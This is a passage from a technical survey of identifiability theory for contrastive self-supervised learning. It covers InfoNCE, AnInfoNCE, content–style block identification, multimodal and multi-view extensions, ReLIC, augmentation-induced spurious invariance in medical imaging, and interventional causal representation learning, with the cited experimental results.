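$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid z),\,q_h(\cdot\mid z)\big)\big],\qquad q_h(\tilde z\mid z)=\frac{e^{h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)/\tau}}{C_h(z)}$$

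where $h=f\circ g$ as before, $C_h(z)$ makes the density integrate to one, and $H$ is the cross-entropy. So InfoNCE measures how well the encoder's similarities describe the true distribution of partners.

A cross-entropy is smallest when the two distributions are equal. Equating them, and setting $\tilde z = z$ to eliminate the constants, gives

$$h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)/\tau=\kappa\, z^\top\tilde z$$

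The encoder therefore preserves dot products up to a constant factor. Its outputs must also have the right length, and outputs of length one match the true distribution exactly only if $\tau = 1/\kappa$. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest letting the network learn the length of its output.

The last step is to show that a map with this property is a rotation or reflection. After rescaling, $h$ preserves dot products exactly. Let $e_1,\dots,e_N$ be perpendicular unit vectors. Their images $h(e_1),\dots,h(e_N)$ are also perpendicular unit vectors. The coordinate of $h(z)$ along $h(e_i)$ is $h(z)^\top h(e_i)=z^\top e_i=z_i$. So $h(z)$ has the same coordinates as $z$, measured along a new set of axes.

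Recovering each factor separately, so that an engineer could delete the ground, requires a loss that changes when the representation is rotated. For factors distributed uniformly in a convex region such as a box, Zimmermann and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative distance. If this distance matches the one that governs how partners differ, the encoder recovers the factors up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). If the matching distance is also an $L^p$ distance with $p \ge 1$, other than the ordinary straight-line distance ($p=2$), the encoder recovers them up to order, sign and scale.

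The exception arises because straight-line distance doesn't change under rotation. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) are 1.41 apart in a straight line, both before and after a 45-degree rotation. If one adds up the differences in each coordinate ($p=1$), they are 2 apart before the rotation and 1.41 after it, so the loss differs between the two solutions. But to choose the right distance, the engineer has to know something about how the factors change between partners.

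A similar guarantee is possible without negative pairs. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) studies nonlinear canonical correlation analysis, which finds functions of two views that correlate as strongly as possible.

### Tests on ten known factors

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theory with ten artificial factors and a random neural network as the mixing function. They used two scores. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true factors that a linear regression on the learned coordinates explains. For the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), they matched each factor with one learned coordinate and averaged the correlations. A rotation therefore lowers the MCC but not $R^2$.

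| Setting | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere, all assumptions met | $R^2$ | 99.4% |
| Wrong distribution of partners, non-uniform factors or wrong output space | $R^2$ | 98.1–99.9% |
| Factors and outputs in a bounded box | MCC | 98.6–99.9% |
| Unbounded outputs, with a rotationally symmetric distribution of partners in the data or the loss | MCC | 43.8–59.7% |

The lowest MCC in the last row is no better than that of the raw observations, which had an MCC of 47% and an $R^2$ of 62–68%. Yet the encoders in that row retained the factors. In one configuration with normally distributed partners, MCC was 58.3% while $R^2$ was 99.6%. Restricting the outputs to a box raised MCC to 99.8%, even though the loss still used straight-line distance. The paper's explanation is that the sides of the box line up with the factors.

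One violation did destroy recovery. The researchers gradually concentrated the factors around a single point, as if all the photographs showed nearly the same scene. $R^2$ stayed high at first but fell drastically once the factors were more concentrated overall than the partners were around each other. A random photograph is then as good a match as the true partner, so the density ratio contains almost no information.

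The other violations were fairly mild, because in all of these simulations each factor changed by a comparable amount between partners and no factor was correlated with another. The high scores therefore don't show that the method tolerates unequal changes or causal dependence.

Tests on images support this reading. Zimmermann and colleagues rendered 250,000 pictures of a coloured object under a spotlight, with ten known factors for position, rotation, colour and lighting. When the training assumptions matched the data, $R^2$ was 96.7%, close to the 98.7% of a network trained on the true factors. $R^2$ fell to 65.7% when they used the usual unit-length outputs, which force factors from a box onto a sphere. It fell to 45.5% when they also made the pairs with standard image augmentations, which is the setup closest to what engineers do in practice.

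Knowing how the two samples in a positive pair differ also helped on pedestrian masks cut from driving videos. Between nearby frames, most factors hardly change and a few change a lot, so a Laplace distribution describes the changes better than a normal one. For frames 0.05 seconds apart and unbounded outputs, the loss based on the Laplace distribution reached an MCC of 77.1%, compared with 58.3% for the loss based on the normal distribution.

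### When augmentations change factors unequally

Rusak and colleagues argue that unequal changes explain much of the gap between theory and practice. A tight crop may change an object's apparent position completely, a blur changes its sharpness moderately, and neither is meant to change its class. They describe such pairs with a separate concentration $\Lambda_{jj}$ for each factor:

$$p(\tilde z\mid z)\propto \exp\Big(-\sum_j \Lambda_{jj}(\tilde z_j-z_j)^2\Big)$$

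A high $\Lambda_{jj}$ means that factor $j$ stays almost the same between partners. If all the concentrations are equal, the formula reduces to the von Mises-Fisher distribution.

InfoNCE weights every output coordinate equally, which is a problem for factors that change a lot between partners. Suppose the ground differs by 0.1 between two partners and the light by 0.8. The squared differences are 0.01 and 0.64, so the light accounts for 98% of the squared distance. The difference in light makes a true pair look unrelated, and the encoder can lower the loss by discarding the light.

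Their alternative, AnInfoNCE (short for anisotropic InfoNCE), learns a positive weight for each coordinate along with the encoder:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,\hat\Lambda)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\frac{e^{-d(x,\tilde x)}}{e^{-d(x,\tilde x)}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-d(x,x_i^-)}}\right]$$

$$d(x,x')=\sum_j\hat\Lambda_{jj}\big(f_j(x)-f_j(x')\big)^2$$

With weights of 50 for the ground and 0.78 for the light, each would contribute about 0.5 to the distance in the example. The encoder could then keep the light in its representation with little penalty.

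The theorem still assumes that the factors are uniformly distributed on a sphere and that the mixing function is continuous and invertible. Any encoder and weights that minimise the loss then recover all the factors up to a block-orthogonal map, which can rotate or reflect factors only within groups with the same concentration. If every concentration is different, each group contains a single factor, so no factors are blended. Unequal changes, which cause InfoNCE to lose factors, therefore give AnInfoNCE a stronger guarantee than that of the original theorem.

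The result also covers hard negative mining, which means choosing negatives that resemble the original observation. If the positives and negatives follow distributions of the same form, with concentrations $\Lambda^+$ and $\Lambda^-$, the loss depends on the difference $\Lambda^+-\Lambda^-$. The guarantee fails if this difference is zero for some factor, because the negatives then match the original on that factor as closely as the positives do, much as in the test with nearly identical scenes.

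In simulations with ten factors, Rusak and colleagues gave five factors one concentration and the other five a different one. InfoNCE failed to recover the five more variable factors, with an $R^2$ near zero, while AnInfoNCE recovered both groups over a wide range of concentrations. The researchers then used a mixing function that was a decoder turning ten numbers into images of handwritten digits. With ten different concentrations between 5 and 50, AnInfoNCE had an $R^2$ of 99.7%, compared with 77.4% for InfoNCE.

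### Better recovery, lower accuracy

The latent factors behind the images in CIFAR10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs, are unknown. Rusak and colleagues therefore measured how accurately a linear classifier could detect augmentations, such as changes in brightness or hue, from the representation. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. They took high accuracy as a sign that the encoder had kept the factors that the augmentations change.

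| Dataset | Loss | Augmentation readout | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | InfoNCE | 57.7% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR10 | AnInfoNCE | 80.5% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 74.4% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 79.3% | 59.0% |

AnInfoNCE kept more information about the augmentations on both datasets, but class accuracy fell. When training also stopped forcing the outputs to length one, augmentation readout on CIFAR10 rose to 91.2% and class accuracy dropped to 83.2%.

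The table describes the layer that engineers normally reuse. The theorem applies to the output of the projector, a small extra network that sits between that layer and the loss during training. At the projector's output, ImageNet accuracy fell much further, from 57.7% to 26.7%.

Engineers choose augmentations that leave an object's class unchanged, so information about the augmentations does little for classification. That could explain why accuracy didn't improve, but not why it fell by nine points on ImageNet. To find the cause, Rusak and colleagues returned to the handwritten digits and changed only how they made the pairs. With pairs generated from the latent factors, AnInfoNCE recovered every factor with no trade-off in accuracy. With ordinary augmentations, it had the higher $R^2$ (0.44 against 0.34) but the lower class accuracy (94% against 97%). The latent factors of the augmented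 pairs also didn't follow the assumed distribution, and their distribution sometimes had two separate peaks.

They then compared combined augmentations with single ones on Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered images with seven object classes and ten known factors. The $R^2$ values below come from a flexible nonlinear regression.

| How the pairs differ | Class accuracy, InfoNCE → AnInfoNCE | Nonlinear $R^2$, InfoNCE → AnInfoNCE |
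|---|---|---|
| Several augmentations combined | 100% → 84% | 0.51 → 0.65 |
| Small crops only | 14% → 37% | 0.10 → 0.44 |
| Large crops only | 26% → 47% | 0.23 → 0.41 |
| Rotations only | 29% → 48% | 0.30 → 0.31 |
| Colour changes only | 90% → 98% | 0.41 → 0.85 |
| Direct changes to the true factors | 100% → 100% | 0.24 → 0.94 |

AnInfoNCE improved both scores with any single augmentation, and there was a trade-off between them only when the augmentations were combined. Rusak and colleagues suspect that one weight per coordinate is too simple to describe the combined effect of several augmentations.

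This evidence is good for Causal3DIdent but less direct for photographs. Engineers can't just switch to a single augmentation, because training on CIFAR10 with colour changes alone cut class accuracy from 90.9% to 48.6%. Rusak and colleagues also found that high concentrations require larger training batches, so optimisation difficulties may contribute. Even with direct changes to the true factors of Causal3DIdent, AnInfoNCE had a linear $R^2$ of only 0.38. The theorem implies linear recovery, so some other assumption must fail there too.

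The class accuracies in these experiments come from ordinary test images, so they don't show which encoder would do better under a distribution shift.

Recovery and performance also do not always go together in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting in an environment. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that practise different behaviours, called skills, each represented by a direction on a sphere. A contrastive loss trains an encoder so that its outputs for two consecutive observations identify the skill. If the changes in the environment's state follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution around the skill's direction, and some further conditions hold, the encoder recovers the state up to a linear map.

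Experiments with simulated robots broadly confirmed the prediction. Practising only a small, fixed set of skills reduced both $R^2$ and the range of states the agent visited. But when the representation had fewer dimensions than the true state, which makes full linear recovery impossible, the agents still did well on new tasks.

### Factors that never change

The AnInfoNCE theorem requires every factor to change at least slightly between partners, but many augmentations leave some factors unchanged. For example, changing the colours in a photo of a cow doesn't change the animal's species. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) study this case in *The Loss Is Not Enough*. They state a "diversity condition", which requires that, from almost any starting point, the distribution of partners can reach every region of the latent space that has positive probability overall. They argue that without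 this condition, no encoder can be guaranteed to recover the geometry of the latent space.

They also prove that when some factors stay fixed, a distorted encoder can have a lower InfoNCE loss than a correct one. Suppose two partners on a sphere share the coordinate 0.6, and their other two coordinates are (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8). Their similarity is 0.36. If an encoder shrinks the two varying coordinates by a tenth and rescales the result to length one, the similarity rises to 0.41. The distortion also spreads the representations less evenly, which the loss penalises. For small distortions, though, halving the distortion halves the gain in similarity and quarters the penalty, so some distortion always lowers the loss. More data or a larger network can't correct this, because the correct encoder doesn't minimise the loss.

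The effect was large in the experiments, which used three coordinates on a sphere and five mixing functions. With all coordinates varying, $R^2$ was at least 0.99. With one coordinate fixed, it fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the mixing functions, and to 0.72 for the fifth, with large differences between runs. Despite these low scores, the encoder may have kept the fixed factor but, after discarding the varying ones, spread it over the whole sphere, bending it so much that a linear regression no longer detects it.

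Zaliaduonis and colleagues tried two remedies. The first draws negatives that share the original observation's fixed factors, so those factors no longer help identify its partner. This gave an $R^2$ of 0.60 to 0.65. With these negatives, a correct encoder is among the best solutions, but incorrect ones can do equally well, and with real photographs nobody knows exactly which negatives qualify. The second remedy gives the encoder an architecture designed to invert the particular mixing function. This raised $R^2$ to between 0.88 and 1.00, but designing such an encoder requires already knowing most of how the factors are mixed.

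For photographs, the nearest equivalent is an architecture that suits images in general. On CIFAR10, the researchers compared a convolutional network, which assumes that nearby pixels are related, with a vision transformer and a plain network without that assumption. The convolutional network was the most accurate under every set of augmentations, and its lead over the plain network grew when they left out cropping. The widest range of augmentations gave the best accuracy. Both findings agree with the theory, but they concern accuracy rather than recovery of the latent factors.

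An engineer who can't make every factor vary can aim to recover only the content block. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) presents this narrower guarantee alongside the theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues.

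## Keeping only what two views share

Given a photo of a cow on grass, an encoder that recovers every factor represents the grass as faithfully as the cow. An engineer who expects the background to change may prefer an encoder that keeps only what the two views in a positive pair share. The theory behind this approach also fits real augmentations better than the full-recovery theorems do, because it allows factors to depend on one another and some factors to stay the same in both views of every pair.

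### An augmented photograph as a counterfactual

Von Kügelgen and colleagues split the latent vector into content $c$ and style $s$. The two views, $x=g(c,s)$ and $\tilde x=g(c,\tilde s)$, have the same content. Only a randomly chosen subset of the style factors changes between them, since a colour distortion shouldn't move the object and a flip shouldn't alter its colour.

The style may depend causally on the content:

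$$c := m_c(u_c), \qquad s := m_s(c, u_s)$$

Here $u_c$ and $u_s$ are independent noise. In the cow photographs, the animal could be the content and the ground the style, because the animal affects the ground. The arrow cannot point from the ground to the animal, because if the ground determined the animal, changing the ground would also change the animal, which would no longer be the same in both views.

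In this model, the second view is a counterfactual, the photograph that would have resulted if only the style had been different. To compute it, one keeps the noise terms of the original photograph, performs a soft intervention on style by replacing $m_s$ with a mechanism that has an extra source of randomness, and renders the picture again. Drawing new noise terms instead would produce a photograph of some other animal.

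### Why the loss needs both alignment and entropy

The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The factors are continuous, and the mixing function is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- Almost every combination of content and style has positive probability density, so the data must include some cows on sand, however few.
- Every style factor has a positive chance of changing between the views, and when it changes, it can move to any nearby value.
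- The engineer knows the number of content factors, $n_c$.

The encoder outputs $n_c$ numbers between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\|f(x)-f(\tilde x)\|^2\big]-H(f(x))$$

where the entropy $H$ is higher the more evenly the outputs spread over their range. Any smooth encoder that minimises this loss block-identifies the content. With many negatives, InfoNCE approximates the same loss, and its uniformity term plays the part of the entropy.

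A small example shows why neither term is enough alone. Suppose one content factor and one style factor are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the second view has the same content but a newly drawn style.

| Encoder output | Alignment term | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | −∞ | ∞ |
| The style, $s$ | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Half the content, $c/2$ | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
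| The content, $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With alignment alone, the constant output would be as good as the content. With entropy alone, the style would be as good.

The proof generalises the last row. The squared distance is never below zero and the entropy of outputs in this range is never above zero, so the loss can't be negative. An encoder reaches zero if it extracts the content and converts each content factor to its percentile given the factors before it, the same construction that ruled out recovery from independent samples. Every other minimiser must therefore also have zero distance and zero entropy.

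Suppose the output of one such minimiser depended on style at some point. Because the function is smooth, its output would also depend on style throughout a small region around that point. With positive probability, both views would fall in that region with different styles and produce different outputs, so the alignment term would be above zero and the function would not be a minimiser. The output therefore depends on content alone. It must also be an invertible function of the content, because a smooth function that flattened or folded the content would concentrate outputs in some places and lower the entropy.

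Nobody knows $n_c$ for photographs, so the encoder's output may have too few or too many dimensions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that an encoder with too few dimensions learns a compressed mixture of the content. One with too many fills the spare dimensions with style, which raises the entropy of its output.

The simulations used five content and five style factors. The learned representation explained at least 98% of the variation in content in every setting. It explained only 7% of the variation in style when the factors were independent, but 80% when style depended on content. The higher figure need not mean that the encoder used the style, because content alone helps to predict style when the two are related.

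### Augmentations that isolated the wrong thing

To test real augmentations, the same researchers created Causal3DIdent. Each image shows one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare, under a coloured spotlight against a coloured background. The class, background and spotlight vary independently, while the object's colour, position and rotation depend on other factors. For instance, a hare's colour tends to match its surroundings.

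The researchers used InfoNCE to train encoders with eight output dimensions, then tried to predict each factor from the output. The table gives accuracy for the class and $R^2$ for the other factors.

| How the two views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
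| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Image rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Direct change to the true positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Direct change to the true hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

None of these changes is meant to alter the object's class, so class should count as content in every row. When the researchers changed the true factors directly, the encoder always kept the class information. With any single image augmentation, the encoder lost most of this information, and with small crops, accuracy in predicting class was no better than guessing among the seven classes.

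Von Kügelgen and colleagues offer several explanations. Colour distortion produces far more combinations of colour than the dataset's single hue factors can, so the augmented pictures lie outside the assumed model. The encoder can then encode some new regularity as content in place of the class. Rotating the image also moves the object, which ties two style factors together and may violate the assumption that style can change to any nearby value. The theorem also concerns the exact minimum of the loss, which training on a finite dataset may not reach.

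Combining small crops with colour distortion, as is common on ImageNet, restored class accuracy to 100%. The researchers conclude that class is then the only content variable, but the table doesn't support a clean separation. Spotlight position has an $R^2$ of 0.93 with this combination, although small crops alone removed it completely. Adding an augmentation should only shrink the set of factors that stay fixed. Most likely, the encoder could no longer match pairs by background hue and filled its eight dimensions with other features that helped to match them.

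The strength of an augmentation also matters. The object's hue could still be predicted with an $R^2$ of 0.87 after large crops, but not after small ones. The theorem only distinguishes fixed factors from changing ones, whereas the AnInfoNCE loss of Rusak and colleagues allows each factor to change by a different amount.

### An image and its caption

Augmentations are not the only source of pairs. A photograph and its caption also share some factors and differ in others, but the rule that turns a scene into pixels is not the one that turns it into words. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, extended the theorem to this case:

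$$x_1=g_1(c,s,m_1),\qquad x_2=g_2(c,\tilde s,m_2)$$

Each modality has its own mixing function and its own private factors, $m_1$ and $m_2$, such as the camera angle for the image and the phrasing for the text. Two separate encoders are trained to minimise the alignment distance between their outputs minus the average of the outputs' entropies. Both encoders then block-identify the content, under assumptions like those for augmentations. The private factors must be independent of everything else.

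For robustness, keeping only what two views share offers a way to discard a factor that no image augmentation changes. If captions never mention the background, it is private to the image, and the encoder should drop it without any image editing. The same mechanism preserves an unwanted background when captions mention it, as in "a cow in a field", because both views then contain it.

Daunhawer and colleagues tested the idea on Multimodal3DIdent, a version of Causal3DIdent with generated captions. Image and text always agreed on the object's shape and rough position, but only loosely on its colour, because each caption drew colour names from one of three palettes. The encoders captured shape and position well unless the output had fewer than three or four dimensions. They mostly discarded factors found only in the image, including the background colour, at every output size.

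Two results depart from the ideal. The text encoder kept some of the phrasing: with five types of phrase, a classifier could identify the type from the encoder's output with 48–80% accuracy. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous factors. Given enough dimensions, the encoders also kept the object's colour, although it was style. The researchers infer that without a limit on capacity, contrastive learning can encode any shared factor, even one that the two views share only approximately. Large models trained on image–caption pairs, such as CLIP, may therefore keep a background that captions mention only occasionally.

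### Many partly overlapping views

Two views share only one block of factors, and the encoder may mix the factors within it. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) generalises the theorem to any number of views, each of which depends on only some of the factors, such as a patient's X-ray, MRI scan and blood test. Content is now defined for each set of views as the factors that affect every view in the set.

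Suppose a farmer has a photograph of a cow, plus a sound recording and a satellite image of the same spot. The photograph depends on the animal, the ground and the light. The recording depends on the animal and the wind, and the satellite image on the ground and the light. The photograph shares only the animal with the recording, and only the ground and the light with the satellite image. The photograph's encoder can therefore learn one block for the animal and another for the ground and the light, and an engineer can delete the second block before training a classifier.

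Training a separate set of encoders for each group of views becomes impractical as the number of views grows. Four views form 11 groups of two or more, which would require 28 encoders. Yao and colleagues instead use one encoder per view, with a learned binary mask for each group that selects the coordinates its views share. The loss aligns the selected coordinates within every group. Among masks that achieve this alignment, the method favours those that select more coordinates, so it doesn't require the size of each block in advance.

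Spreading the outputs evenly makes their coordinates independent, but the true factors may be dependent. The method therefore applies the entropy term to a further transformation of each encoder's output. The encoder must still preserve information, but its output can have dependent coordinates.

Recovered blocks can also be combined. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two of them:

| Combination | Extra condition |
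|---|---|
| Factors in both blocks | None |
| Factors in $C_1$ but not $C_2$ | They are independent of the factors in both |
| Factors in either block | The shared part and the two remainders are mutually independent |

The extra conditions matter for spurious features. Suppose one pair of views yields the animal and the ground together, and another pair yields the animal alone. Subtracting the second block from the first isolates the ground only if animal and ground are independent, which they aren't when they are spuriously correlated. A further view that shares the ground but not the animal avoids this problem.

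In simulations with four views and independent factors, the learned blocks predicted the content with an $R^2$ near 1 and the other factors with an $R^2$ near 0. A test with two images and a caption reproduced the earlier two-view results in one training run, although the researchers supplied the true content assignments. The method was less successful at separating individual factors. It scored 0.42 and 0.30 on two image datasets, using a standard measure that equals 1 when each coordinate tracks a single factor. An older method based on reconstructing images scored 0.11 and 0.09.

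Yao and colleagues note that if the overlaps between views isolate every factor up to its own invertible function, existing causal discovery algorithms can infer the causal graph, provided that the original relations among the factors are nonlinear with additive noise.

### ReLIC: penalising predictions that change

*Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (Mitrovic et al., 2020) linked augmentation to causality before the content and style theorem appeared. Its method, ReLIC, assumes a causal graph in which content $c$ and style both produce the image, but only content affects the label $Y$. Intervening on style then leaves $P(Y\mid c)$ unchanged, so ReLIC aims to learn a representation whose relationship to $Y$ also stays the same under such interventions.

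Because the labels are unknown during pretraining, ReLIC replaces them with the most detailed classification task possible, in which every image is its own class. Any ordinary task, such as telling cats from dogs, merges some of these classes. Mitrovic and colleagues prove that if style interventions don't affect predictions made from the representation on the detailed task, they don't affect predictions on the coarser tasks either. ReLIC uses augmentations to approximate these interventions.

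Let $p^{a}(j\mid x_i)$ be the probability that the model matches image $i$ to candidate $j$ when $a$ is the pair of augmentations applied to the image and the candidates. The loss is

$$-\sum_i\sum_a \log p^{a}(i\mid x_i)\;+\;\alpha\sum_i\sum_{a,b}\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{a}(\cdot\mid x_i),\,p^{b}(\cdot\mid x_i)\big)$$

The first term is the usual contrastive loss. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ.

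Suppose the model matches a cow photograph to its true partner with probability 0.7, to a horse with 0.2 and to a tractor with 0.1. Under a different colour distortion, the horse and tractor probabilities swap. The contrastive loss is 0.36 both times, because it depends only on the true partner's probability. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.07, so ReLIC also penalises the change in how the cow relates to the other images.

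The causal argument leaves out the case where robustness matters most, a spurious feature such as grass that accompanies cows in training. Its graph makes content and style independent, and only content affects the label, so style can't predict the label. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also point out that ReLIC does not address identifiability. And the guarantee requires invariance under every style intervention, whereas training covers only those that the augmentations imitate.

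Mitrovic and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on two shifted versions of it. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise, and ImageNet-R shows the same classes in other renditions, such as paintings. They compared ReLIC with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, and with BYOL, which uses no negatives and trains the encoder to match a slowly updated copy of itself. Lower scores are better on both test sets.

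| Method | ImageNet-R error | ImageNet-C mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 63.9% | 76.7 |
| SimCLR | 81.7% | 87.5 |
| ReLIC | 77.4% | 76.4 |
| BYOL | 77.0% | 72.3 |
| ReLIC with a slowly updated copy | 76.2% | 70.8 |

ReLIC was only one point more accurate than SimCLR on ordinary ImageNet (70.3% against 69.3%) but 4.3 points more accurate on ImageNet-R, so the penalty did more than improve the classifier in general. In a like-for-like comparison, ReLIC beat BYOL by just 0.8 points. Ordinary supervised training made far fewer errors on ImageNet-R than any of the self-supervised methods. One plausible reason the results differ between the datasets is that the training augmentations included blurring and colour distortion, which resemble corruptions much more than paintings.

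*Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (2022) introduced the main successor, ReLICv2, which added new kinds of views. Tomasev, Bica and colleagues trained a network without labels to separate foreground from background, then removed the background from a small share of the training images. They also compared several large crops and two small ones of each image. With a standard ResNet-50 network, ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.8% to 77.1%, above the supervised baseline of 76.5%. They also report better out-of-distribution results than earlier self-supervised methods.

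Removing backgrounds changes which factors count as style, and the KL penalty could not have done that alone. If both views of every pair contain the same grass, predictions that rely on grass don't change between them.

### A background that no augmentation changes

On Causal3DIdent, an encoder trained with crops alone kept background hue completely ($R^2$ of 1.00), while class accuracy was at most 28%. The two views shared the hue, as the loss requires, but it did not help the encoder recognise the object.

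Background and class were independent in that dataset, so it doesn't show what happens when the background is also a spurious feature. In the earlier example of an object and a background, the best classifier on the training data relied on the background and failed once the correlation between background and class reversed. An encoder that block-identifies the content doesn't prevent this failure, because the background is part of the content.

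Colour distortion solved the problem in Causal3DIdent, where the background is a single plain colour. Grass is harder to remove because its texture remains when the colour is gone. The masks in ReLICv2 are meant to remove the whole background, but Tomasev and colleagues note that they work less well when foreground and background have similar colours, so a camouflaged hare would be difficult to separate from its surroundings.

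### A disease sign that an augmentation erases

The opposite mistake is to vary something that the label depends on. If a faint bright patch on a scan is the only sign of a disease, and an augmentation changes the scan's brightness, the patch's brightness becomes style. In the ideal case of the theorem, the encoder then discards it entirely, and no linear head can recover it.

Wei and Yuan (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Invariance in Contrastive Learning*, study this risk in medical imaging. They argue that cropping and changes of intensity, which rarely turn a cat into something else, can hide the details on which a diagnosis rests. Their encoder represents each view as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ for every coordinate $j$, and aligns the distributions of two views with the loss

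$$\frac14\sum_j\left[\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_j'^2}\right)(\mu_j-\mu_j')^2+\left(\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j'}-\frac{\sigma_j'}{\sigma_j}\right)^2\right]$$

where a prime marks the second view. If two means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the coordinate contributes 0.5. If both variances are 4, it contributes 0.125. The encoder can thus reduce the pressure to agree on coordinates that the augmentations disturb, while a further term keeps the variances from growing without limit.

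Wei and Yuan pretrained a network on CT scans with three strengths of augmentation, then fine-tuned it to outline 13 abdominal organs. The scores measure overlap with the correct outlines, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Method | Rotation and masking | Plus intensity changes and noise | Plus scaling, shearing and shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contrastive baseline | 81.07 | 80.75 | 80.65 |
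| Probabilistic version | 83.02 | 83.20 | 83.27 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the baseline fell by only 0.42 points, and the evaluation set contained six scans. Fine-tuning may also have restored features that pretraining had removed, so a frozen encoder would have been a stricter test. The most important limitation is that the experiment tested liver outlining, which is a different task from detecting a faint sign of disease.

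Wei and Yuan came closest to testing diagnosis when they classified chest scans as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. Accuracy was 88.96% with the standard contrastive loss and 92.19% with the probabilistic one. They didn't vary the augmentations in this test, so the gain could have come from better pretraining in general. No experiment shows directly that an augmentation erased a disease sign.

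Wei and Yuan's theorem also doesn't address the worst case, in which the augmentations always destroy a disease sign. It models each view's mean as a fixed code that survives augmentation, plus noise. Weighting the views by reliability then estimates the code at least as accurately as a simple average does, provided that the learned variances match the noise. A sign that the augmentations always destroy isn't part of that code, so a better estimate of the code doesn't recover it. Wei and Yuan also list changes of scanner, vendor and hospital protocol among the conditions under which performance can still degrade. The content and style theorem clearly implies that a disease sign can be erased, but their study is only weak evidence of how often this happens.

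### Auditing a set of augmentations

Wei and Yuan doubt that hand-designed augmentations are the answer, because they require medical expertise and because pretraining usually precedes the choice of task. An engineer who already knows the task and the likely shift is in a better position, and can compare them with the augmentations before training. For a cow detector that will move from farms to beaches, the comparison might look like this:

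| Factor | Will the shift change it? | Does the label need it? | Effect of crops and colour distortion | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Yes | No | Both views usually keep its texture | Remove or replace backgrounds |
| Colour of the light | Yes | No | Varies widely | Keep the colour distortion |
| Animal's shape | No | Yes | Very small crops can remove it | Set a minimum crop size |
| Coat colour | No | Only to tell breeds apart | Varies widely | Weaken the distortion if breed matters |

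The first and third rows show the two dangerous combinations. In the first, the shift will change a factor that the augmentations leave alone. In the third, the augmentations can destroy a factor that the label needs. If both views of a pair are augmented, a factor counts as varied when either transformation changes it.

An augmentation can have side effects that are easy to miss without looking at the images. For example, rotating an image can also move the object within it. The engineer should therefore look at a sample of augmented images and ask someone who knows the subject to label them. If a radiologist can no longer see the disease in an augmented scan, training on that pair pushes the encoder to discard information about the disease.

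After training, the engineer can measure what the encoder kept by using a small annotated set to predict each factor from the frozen representation. If the factors are correlated, the engineer needs a baseline to interpret the accuracy. For example, if 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of the other animals don't, the animal alone predicts the ground with 90% accuracy. Only accuracy above 90% would show that the representation contains further information about the ground. The engineer can test this more directly by pasting the same animal onto a new background and measuring how much the representation changes.

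One set of augmentations may not be enough when a factor helps some tasks and harms others. Rusak and colleagues describe leave-one-out contrastive learning, which trains several embeddings and omits a different augmentation from each. The embedding trained without colour distortion can then retain coat colour for a breed classifier, while another ignores it. Someone still has to choose between them for each new task, which requires knowing whether colour will still be a reliable predictor at the new site.

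## Using interventions to form the contrast

Data from interventions can reveal which factors cause which, whereas image crops and captions can reveal only which factors two views share. For example, irrigating a field makes the soil wetter and the grass taller, while mowing it makes the grass shorter and leaves the soil unchanged. An encoder that learns to distinguish photographs of irrigated or mown fields from those of untreated fields can therefore learn both the variables, soil moisture and grass height, and which one causes the other.

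*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran et al., 2023) presents a contrastive algorithm based on this idea, along with an identifiability theorem. It assumes one dataset collected without intervention and several others, each collected under a different intervention. The same unit doesn't have to be observed in two datasets, and the latent variable changed by each intervention can be unknown.

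### Why the log-odds are quadratic

The latent variables follow a linear causal model with Gaussian noise:

$$z_i := \sum_j a_{ij} z_j + \sigma_i\epsilon_i$$

The coefficient $a_{ij}$ is non-zero only if $z_j$ is a direct cause of $z_i$, and the graph has no cycles. The mixing function $g$ can be almost any smooth, invertible function.

Each intervention targets one variable, $z_t$. A "perfect" intervention cuts that variable off from its causes and draws it from a new Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma_t$. The equations for the other variables stay the same.

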